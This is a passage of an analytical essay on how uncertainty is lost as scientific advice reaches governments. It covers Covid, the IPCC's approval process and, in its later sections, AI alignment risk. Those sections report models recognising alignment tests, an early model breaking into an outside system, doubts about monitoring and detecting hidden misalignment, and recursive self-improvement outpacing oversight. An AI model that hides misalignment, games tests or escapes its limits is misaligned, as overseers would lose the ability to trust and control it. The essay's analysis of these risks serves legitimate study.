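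The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted the first criticism in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He conceded that "established" had been "too definitive" and blamed the effort to condense an 800-page report. On the second criticism, he replied that the academic paper had not made its assumption clear. He added that the Inquiry's broader conclusion rested on a consensus of the evidence and not on one model. The Inquiry has since tightened its checks on statistics in summaries.

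The Government Office for Science had also added a caveat to that consensus in January 2024, pointing out that when witnesses said the country should have acted earlier, it was not always clear whether they meant the compulsory lockdown or the voluntary measures. Two years later, the regulator found much the same ambiguity in the 23,000 figure.

Other critics think the Inquiry accepted a contested premise. The statistician Simon Wood had inferred from death records that infections were probably already falling before the lockdown of 23 March. If so, the voluntary measures may have done more, and compulsion less, than the Inquiry supposed. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, both of Oxford, have also challenged the figure. Wood's analysis does not settle the question, because inferring infections from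 deaths requires assumptions, particularly about how long people take to die. But it does show that "established" was wrong for reasons beyond the usual margin of error.

Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, that official statistics tended to exaggerate the risk from Covid and understate the risks of the response. Evidence to the Inquiry gives some support to the second claim. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said that the Treasury had no estimate of the jobs or output that would be lost with a lockdown or without one, because there were too many unknowns. The epidemiologists also faced many unknowns, but they produced scenarios. Ministers therefore had very uncertain numbers for deaths and no overall number for the economic damage.

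## How are climate findings changed when governments approve the summary?

SAGE's two co-chairs signed off its minutes before officials sent them around government. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments have to agree to every line of the summary written for them.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Instead, scientists, most of them unpaid for this work, review published studies in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways of limiting it. They write long chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. The scientists then draft a Summary for Policymakers, and government delegates meet for about a week to approve it line by line. Delegates do not approve the chapters line by line. In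 2014 the working group on limiting climate change condensed more than 2,000 pages of chapters into a 33-page summary.

*The Politics of Approval* describes how sentences from the summary travel into ministers' speeches, press coverage and international negotiations.

### The two scales

The IPCC's 2007 report said the Himalayan glaciers would "very likely" melt completely by 2035, although the intended date was some three centuries away. Mistakes like this led to an independent review, which recommended that the working groups describe uncertainty more consistently. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the two scales that authors used in the next two rounds of reports.

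The first scale gives a confidence level. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. They don't use a formula, but more evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only those two ratings.

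The second scale gives a likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0% to 5%. The IPCC's ranges overlap, whereas the British yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges. A 2% risk is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale, but "unlikely" in a British intelligence paper starts at about 25%. An adviser who copies the word from one kind of document into the other can change the probability it conveys more than tenfold.

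The IPCC's 2013 report used both scales for climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, quotes the finding, which has three parts:

- The warming is "likely" to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (at least a 66% chance), with high confidence.
- It is "extremely unlikely" to be below 1°C (at most 5%), with high confidence.
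- It is "very unlikely" to be above 6°C (at most 10%), with medium confidence.

ODNI would not let an American intelligence analyst combine likelihood and confidence like this, but doing so is useful here because it shows that scientists were less confident in their estimate for the most dangerous outcome. A briefing that quoted only the first part would omit a chance of up to one in ten that warming would exceed 6°C.

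The word "likely" can also conceal deliberate caution. Dethier describes how the IPCC estimated human-caused warming for 2010–2019 from three studies, whose 90% ranges were 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that contained all three, which was 0.8–1.3°C. Although this was wider than any of the original ranges, the IPCC called it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. This caution leaves room for errors that the studies might share, but readers who see only the final range cannot tell that it was applied.

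The authors themselves disagree about what the terms mean. In 2018 Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who were working on the IPCC's sixth round of reports. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance note always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The researchers then asked what range of probabilities each combination of terms suggested, and checked whether the answers fell within the official range:

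| Combination | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |

When the experts saw "medium confidence", they gave probabilities closer to 50%, as though weaker evidence made likely events less likely and unlikely events more likely. The guidance note treats confidence and likelihood as separate scales. It also advises authors to use likelihood terms only when confidence is high, so the medium-confidence questions tested a combination that should be rare. Many people skipped questions, and only 16 physical scientists answered those about the guidance. Still, even for "likely" with high confidence, about half the answers fell outside the official range, and ministers have had much less practice with these terms than the people who write the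 reports.

### What the authors leave out first

Some findings disappear before any government delegate sees the draft summary. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, draws on Janzwood (2020), who compared chapters with summaries in three special reports from 2018 and 2019. Statements of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but nearly vanished from the summaries. The separate ratings of evidence and agreement also nearly vanished, making up at most 1.5% of the uncertainty terms in any of the three summaries. Confidence levels had largely replaced them, so a reader can no longer tell thin evidence from disagreement, as with SAGE's ratings.

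The two 2019 summaries had about 11 uncertainty terms per page, compared with an average of 4.3 in the 2007 summaries. Authors were labelling the uncertainty of more findings while choosing to include the ones they were surest of.

Janzwood also interviewed 14 authors and IPCC officials about this. They said that space was short and that a summary should concentrate on robust findings. One author expected governments to ask why scientists were reporting something in which they had low confidence. However, the guidance note reserves low-confidence statements for areas of major concern, where a government might want a warning before the evidence is good. Interviewees said such statements sometimes reached the summary if an author defended them vigorously. Authors also merged several findings into a broader one with a single confidence level, and some added the uncertainty terms only after writing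 the text. Few of the interviewees had worked on the physical science reports, where practice may differ.

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, found too much caution. The researchers counted 3,191 uncertainty terms in the 2013 physical science report. In its Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", the weaker terms on that scale. The strongest terms never exceeded 8% in the summaries or the main text of the chapters. They called the tone "remarkably conservative" and blamed the guidance, the complexity of the climate, and pressure from opponents of climate science, which makes report authors afraid of overstating their findings.

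The counts are solid, but they don't fully support the conclusion. The IPCC puts no label on findings it considers established facts, so the counts exclude many of its strongest statements. An author can also turn a "likely" range into a "very likely" one by widening it, which changes the label without strengthening the claim. In the 2013 report, the average confidence level was about the same in the summary as in the chapters, so that report does not show the filtering that Janzwood found in the later ones.

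The same summary can have both problems. Leaving out weakly supported findings makes the science look more settled than it is, while cautious wording makes the remaining findings sound weaker than the evidence warrants.

### The missing ice

The best-known omission concerns sea level. The 2007 summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range included the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and the gradual response of the ice sheets, but left out faster processes in which ice slides into the sea, because the available models could not represent them.

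Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's search for consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. According to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, rapid ice loss had already significantly affected sea level over the previous 15 years. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The 2001 summary included a number for its possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention it.

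The 2007 range was also narrower than the 2001 range, and its upper end was lower, even though new observations had shown that the ice models were inadequate. A reader who compared the two ranges would have concluded that scientists had become more certain and that the danger had shrunk.

The summary acknowledged that the ice sheets might contribute more, but it attached no number to this caveat. Oppenheimer and colleagues warned that policymakers would focus on the figures they were given. A city that raised its flood walls by 60 cm would have covered the whole published range but made no allowance for rapid ice loss. A briefing that quoted only "18 to 59 cm" was therefore harmful by the test of whether a cut could change a decision.

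*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter replying to this criticism, called several of its statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the working group to understate the risk. The 2007 authors can reasonably be defended, since they had no sound model and said what they had excluded. But Oppenheimer and colleagues had already noted that they could have surveyed experts for their estimates. The 2010 guidance moved towards this by encouraging authors to report unlikely but severe outcomes, with numbers where possible, and suggesting that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it. Writing down estimates first would have revealed the disagreements within Kent's board in 1951 and among the swine flu experts in 1976.

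### A week in Berlin

Representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary on limiting climate change. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) recorded the discussion, which makes it possible to compare some of the draft with what governments accepted:

| Subject | Draft | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted since 1750 | "More than half", about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, in the last 40 years (high confidence) | "About half" in the last 40 years (high confidence) |
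| Warming without further action | Higher temperatures "cannot be excluded" | Sentence deleted |
| Emission cuts by 2050 in the scenarios with about the lowest concentrations | 40% to 70% | 40% to 70% |
| Emissions by countries' income level | Figures and text | All deleted, with the references to the chapters |

China asked for the first change because estimates of emissions from forests and land use were very uncertain, which was a reasonable ground for questioning the confidence level. The authors replied that they had high confidence in the general statement, whatever the exact numbers, and the approved version kept the confidence level but dropped the numbers. China also proposed the second change, which removed a caveat about the worst outcomes. The summary still gave a range of temperatures, but without the caveat a reader could more easily mistake the top of the range for a limit.

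Governments sometimes added caveats too. After Bolivia and Saudi Arabia objected, governments added that the scenarios had limitations and that developments outside their range were possible. Several developing countries wanted to remove the figure of 40% to 70% for emissions cuts, which they considered a disguised instruction, but it stayed in the summary.

The dispute over income levels lasted most of the week. The drafters considered income the most important influence on emissions they had assessed, and wanted to show how emissions had grown in four groups of countries. Opponents objected that the World Bank had designed the groups for other purposes, and that negotiators would use the figures in talks on a new climate agreement. Unable to find a compromise, delegates deleted the figures and the related text. One country proposed at least telling readers which chapters contained the material,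 but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed even that.

The section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, an economist who led the chapter it was based on, complained about the approval process in a letter to the working group's chairs, published as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (2014). A small group of delegates began work on the section at about 11 p.m. on the final Friday, with two hours to agree on text. Stavins estimated that they deleted almost 75% of it, while Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* puts the cut at 66%. Many of the delegates were climate negotiators, so they were approving a review of research on their own work. Stavins recalled that one or two countries could get an example or sentence removed, because a single objection can stop the whole approval.

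He did not accuse anyone of falsifying the science. In *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up in Resources, he pointed out that governments had deleted text from the section but added none, because they could not agree. The chapters and a longer Technical Summary remained intact.

Deleting a whole finding misleads readers in a different way from removing its caveat. When governments disagree about an IPCC finding, the summary may omit it, and readers cannot tell whether the evidence was weak, the subject was unimportant or a delegation objected. By contrast, ministers might at least see "moderate confidence" when SAGE's modellers disagreed.

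### Uncertainty as a negotiating tool

The two scales give governments a technical way to contest a finding. In 2021, when the panel approved its latest physical science summary, Saudi Arabia repeatedly questioned statements without numbers and words that were not on either scale. It objected to calling human influence on the climate "unequivocal". Delegates agreed on a sentence that named the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system", and the authors kept the finding as a statement of fact. *Uncertainty* interprets such objections as partly a way to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings that are hard to quantify.

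Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean, rather than stating this as a fact. The scientists kept the wording because natural variation could hide the difference for a time. In both cases they defended their own judgement, which is easier when a chapter sets out the evidence behind each term.

Delegates had more success with the mitigation summary in the same round of reports, the sixth. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, a 2025 study, reports that fossil-fuel producers secured the removal of references to the need to phase out fossil fuels. A spokesperson for a later UN climate conference defended the United Arab Emirates as simply "quoting the science". Governments can therefore remove a statement from a summary and later treat the remaining text as the whole of the science.

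National interests may also influence a report through its authors. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that ties between an author and a government from the same country can bias a report, and they examine government comments on the same mitigation summary. If they are right, moving the final decision from delegates to scientists would not remove all national influence.

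### What governments get in return

Approval gives the summary a political standing that scientists alone could not give it. *Governmental Approval* (2022) describes governments' endorsement as a key element of the IPCC's perceived success. After 2021, Saudi Arabia could not easily dismiss human-caused warming as the opinion of foreign academics, because its own delegates had accepted the sentence stating it. That standing may justify a week of argument and some loss of precision when powerful countries would prefer to deny a finding.

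Government approval is a worse trade-off for findings that are uncertain or that assign responsibility. Authors tend to hold back uncertain findings before governments review the summary, and any delegation can block findings that assign responsibility. The approved summary therefore leans towards statements that no government will contest. None of the studies shows whether governments act sooner on an approved summary than they would on a franker one written by scientists alone, so the value of government endorsement is largely a matter of judgement.

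Whether the approved summary is enough depends on what the reader has to decide. A minister who needs to know whether people are warming the planet can rely on it. If she is deciding how high to build a flood barrier, she also needs the unlikely outcomes, which her advisers should look for in the full report's chapters. Stavins urged the IPCC to direct the public to the Technical Summary and the chapter summaries for a similar reason.

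An international AI report modelled on the IPCC could keep the government-approved summary and publish a second one under the scientists' names alone. Governments would still endorse the first, and readers could compare the two to see what approval had removed. Governments should have no veto over the scientists' version, since delegates in Berlin refused even a reference to the chapters containing what they had cut.

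## What do governments learn about the uncertainty in alignment risk?

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment, but governments do not approve its text. Advisers nominated by countries and international organisations give only technical feedback. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies comment on drafts, but neither they nor the advisers have a veto. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a writing team of over 30 people have full discretion over the content, so they are responsible for any caveat missing from the summary.

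### Loss of control at two lengths

Bengio and colleagues give loss of control about eight pages in the 2026 edition and one paragraph in its executive summary, which leaves out more than the experts' disagreement:

| Subject | Full section | Executive summary paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Some experts consider human extinction plausible | Not mentioned |
| Likelihood | Expert opinion "varies greatly" | Not mentioned |
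| Present systems | Early signs of the relevant capabilities, but below the level needed | They "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving |
| Tests | Models increasingly tell tests from real use | The same point |
| Future systems | Too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would grow into a loss of control | Not mentioned |

The summary had room to include the disagreement, since its next paragraph gives both sides of economists' debate about AI's effect on jobs in one sentence. The executive summary of the first edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. A minister who read only the two summaries could conclude that the experts had resolved their disagreement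 in the year between them.

Even the full section gives no probability or confidence level for loss of control. It attributes the competing views to "some experts" and "others", with numbered references to their papers, so a reader can't tell whether "some" means five people or half the field. The section doesn't name Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, or Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly, although both are senior advisers to the report.

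The authors used numbers elsewhere. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, and with the OECD on four scenarios for progress up to 2030. For loss of control, they list a lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the main gaps in the evidence. It was reasonable not to invent a figure, but they could have reported the range of published expert estimates. Without a range, a minister cannot compare the risk with her decision threshold.

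The statement about present systems also has a date, which is easy to lose. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. It adds that the length of task agents can handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, a rate at which it more than triples in a year. An official who copies "current systems lack the capabilities" into a briefing in December 2026 is therefore describing systems from a year earlier, before the break-ins that Anthropic and AISI reported last summer.

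The UN General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 with a wider remit. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition partly to complement it, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Governments that want to cover the full range of subjects will have to combine two sets of reports, which may not use words like "likely" in the same way.

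### What a 21.5% chance of catastrophe includes

Expert surveys provide numerical estimates of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The panel estimated that if organisations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest estimate, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

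The 21.5% figure covers mass harm from an AI system's abilities, whether the cause is misuse by people, misalignment or an accident. It does not show how much of the 21.5% comes from misalignment, so a briefing could easily present it wrongly as the experts' estimate of alignment risk.

"Catastrophe" is also broad, so two experts who both answered "20%" may have had very different events in mind. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so an AI failure as costly as that would count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

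The published figures are averages across the panel, and the confidence interval around an average can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely. It is easily misread as the range of expert opinion. If half of a 70-person panel said 1% and the other half said 42%, the average would be 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 26%. That is almost exactly the published interval, yet no expert on the panel would believe a number near 21.5%. A minister with a threshold of 10% would learn from the average that the precaution is worthwhile, but not that half her advisers would reject it.

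The 21.5% also depends on the assumption that nobody takes extra precautions against AI risks. When the experts imagined "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities. Competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 10% or less. A minister deciding whether to pay for mitigations needs the figures with and without them, because the difference is the experts' estimate of how much mitigations would reduce each risk.

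She also can't combine the categories into a single probability, because they overlap. As Saeri and colleagues point out, an AI that helps somebody build a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 24 risks were separate and independent, with 18 of them at 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89%, but with overlapping categories that figure would count some catastrophes twice.

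They also warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. That warning is in a footnote, while "18 of 24" is in the abstract. They were more careful with the risk to the welfare of AI systems. They left it out of the main chart and explained that the severity scale had no category for harm to an AI, and that several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question.

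Their introduction also loses some uncertainty when it cites a 2022 forecasting tournament as putting the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the median for the specialists in AI risk, while the median for the tournament's superforecasters was 0.38%, about eight times lower. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and largely failed, which is arguably the tournament's most useful finding for a government.

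### How wording moves the answer

An older survey shows how much depends on the question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and put different versions of a question about human extinction to different groups:

| How probable is it that… | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16% |
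| human inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 10% | 19% |
| future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14% |

The second question describes one way in which the event in the first could happen, so its probability cannot be higher, yet the median answer was twice as high. People tend to choose round numbers, which exaggerates small differences between medians, and the averages differed much less. Still, a campaigner could truthfully give a minister any of three figures, 5%, 10% or 16%, as the typical AI researcher's estimate of the risk.

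Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2116 when asked the same about every occupation. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Progress since 2023 has made both dates poor guides to what experts expect now, but the 69-year gap is still a good reason to check what an expert was asked before using their number.

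People in the field often ask each other for a **p(doom)**, short for "probability of doom". Though handy in conversation, the term is nearly useless in a briefing because it merges several questions. "Doom" may mean that everybody dies, that people survive but have no say over their future, or just that things go very badly. The period may be ten years or unlimited. Some people include misuse and war, while others count only misaligned AI.

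For a minister, the worst confusion is over whether an expert's p(doom) already includes her own response. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of disaster is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they impose strict controls, and considers the two responses equally likely. The expert's p(doom) is then 12.5%. A minister deciding whether to impose the controls cannot use that figure, because she needs to know that the expert expects them to cut the risk by 15 percentage points. Another expert might also say 12.5% but think controls would make no difference.

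### A verdict of "low"

A third kind of evidence is developers' published assessments of their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but warned that some misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed.

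According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a 186-page document, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old label. A minister who hears only that the risk is rated "low" will probably be reassured, and will not learn that the rating rose. She may also not learn that it covers models as they stood on 15 July.

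The rating combines judgements of very different strength. Anthropic calls severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely", but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had it. It lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment.

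In October METR published its outside review. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

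The reason for a low risk determines how long it will stay low. In this invented comparison, a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, to be capable enough, and to get past the safeguards:

| | Harmful aims | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once a model is certainly capable enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low because the model is weak | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% | 5% |
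| Low because the model is well aligned | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Both models have the same risk today, and a briefing could call either "low". As capabilities improve, the first model's risk grows a hundredfold, while the second's only doubles. METR's explanation resembles the first row, so a government that accepted METR's judgement in October would have had good reason to prepare for a higher risk from later models.

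The doubt about detection matters just as much, because passing a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably pass too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that 95% of safe models pass a test. If only 10% of dangerous models pass, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 1%. If 80% of them pass, it falls only to about 9%. Anthropic has found it hard to know which kind of test it has. In its March review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already raised the concern that alignment tests are weaker evidence when models recognise them as tests.

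An early version of that model had broken into an outside system in January. Anthropic identified the incident only in August, so neither its February risk report on Opus 4.6 nor METR's March review could take it into account. The August report also disclosed that a filter meant to stop misuse in chemistry and biology had a gap for 11 months before the company noticed. According to ai.rud.is, this led to a retroactive change in that rating. The gap concerned misuse rather than alignment, but it shows that a risk rating can be wrong for most of a year before anyone finds out.

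METR's agreement is easier to repeat than its reasons for agreeing. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) covered the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where he wrote in a heading that METR questions the report's methodology "But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is fair and keeps the criticism, but "affirms" sounds firmer than a best guess, and the heading omits the limited capabilities on which that guess depended.

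### Evidence that governments cannot see

Some of the evidence behind these verdicts is secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. It has begun to give a METR team access similar to its own employees'.

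In at least one case, examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government reader might still assume that the hidden evidence is more reassuring than the public evidence, much as readers of the British dossier on Iraq could assume that the secret intelligence was firmer.

Wording can also differ between the public and private versions. The public report in August said that AI was making Anthropic's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the possibility of a figure above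 two, which would have concerned a cautious reader most.

Secrecy affects some reviews more than others. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

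Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while depending on opaque judgement. Auditors usually check claims against settled methods, but there are none for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. Her argument is strongest for an evaluator's overall verdict. A government can reasonably accept METR's report that a log contains a break-in. But when METR judges from secret evidence that a risk is low, the government has no way to find out whether other experts would disagree if they saw the same evidence. Publishing all the evidence could help other developers build dangerous systems faster, so a government would do better to have its own scientists read the private version.

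Governments can also miss the uncertainty when they hear directly from a developer. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that the break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected them to the internet, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they attacked them. Members of Congress had received only one explanation of a disputed event, and it came from the party with the most to lose. Mowshowitz reports that the company later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

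### A forecast in a budget speech

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. When asked for its sources under the EU's rules on access to documents, the Commission pointed to public remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. In November dozens of scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, which they regarded as company marketing.

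AI has progressed very fast since then, and the scientists' dismissal of the forecast as hype now looks mistaken. The heads of AI companies also knew things about their unreleased models that university researchers did not. But these executives had an interest in making human-level AI sound close, so von der Leyen's audience needed to know that the forecast came from them. It also needed to know what "approach human reasoning" meant, how likely the Commission thought it was, and that many scientists disagreed.

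At least one of the company heads had been more careful than she was. In an essay of October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, but that it might take much longer. He was giving the early end of a range, whereas her "we expect" describes the middle. Her comparison with 2050 also leaves out the range. Dates like that are usually the year by which surveyed experts think the chance will reach 50%. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but also a 10% chance that it could by 2027. Experts had therefore not ruled out early arrival, and a more accurate speech would have said that the odds of it had risen.

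The missing caveats may have done little harm to the decision she was discussing. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, and added that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. Even a one-in-ten chance of such a large change would have supported more flexibility. The omissions matter more to a national ministry official deciding how quickly to prepare for advanced AI. That official could easily take "we expect" for the considered assessment of the Commission's own experts, and give it more weight than the same words from a company selling AI.

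## How did one AI warning change on its way to the headlines in November 2026?

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He asked AISI to publish the four-page letter it had sent him the day before, so readers can compare his words with a technical assessment. Von der Leyen's audience had no such assessment when she told them that AI would soon approach human reasoning. With the letter, readers can also trace Burnham's warning from scientists to headlines, which took little more than a day.

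The letter concerns **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human involvement. AISI's primer on the subject, published the same Monday, links it to alignment risk because AI systems shape the next generation more as they do more of the research, and because faster progress could leave too little time to develop and test safety measures.

### Evidence from two companies

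On 5 November METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". If both figures are right, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR could not publish most of its best evidence, because Anthropic had redacted it.

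Some of these limits disappeared within two weeks. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) wrote that progress in AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that METR attributed most of this to the company's use of AI. The blogger warned readers about the redactions and about Anthropic's interest in showing an acceleration shortly before it sold shares to the public. But the summary of METR's finding left out its "substantial uncertainty" and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

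According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant that AI helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it builds them with hardly any human involvement.

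It is unclear whether AISI used either company's evidence in its advice. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in the letter that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". METR's assessment would fit that description, but none of the passages reporters quoted names METR or Google DeepMind. AISI also tests models itself and works with developers, so it may have had other evidence. A minister would want to know which evidence it used, because an acceleration at one company is weaker grounds for alarm if a rival has looked for the same effect and found little.

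### Four documents in two days

In the letter's main judgement, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this sentence aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office summarised his appearance in a press notice, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

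| Document | Likelihood | Confidence | Caveats and dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's letter | AI "could" advance faster than oversight and control | "Highly uncertain" | Applies "on the current course"; no dissent in the passages reporters quoted |
| Burnham to MPs | The same "could", but also "We're at the tipping point" | "Highly uncertain", read aloud | "On the current course"; not "all doom" |
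| Press notice | "Could be approaching" a moment with little or no human role, but also "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" | None | No mention of AISI's doubts or of dissent |
| AISI's primer | Faster research "could outpace" safety work | How far and how fast automation will go is "uncertain" | Progress could slow down; people still set research priorities |

Burnham therefore kept a caveat that his press office left out. Reporters who listened to him could quote it without relying on the notice. The Straits Times ran a Reuters story that quoted the whole sentence and attributed it to his evidence to the committee. When one person removes a caveat from a briefing, people who get the information later usually never see it, but this warning reached the public by several routes at once.

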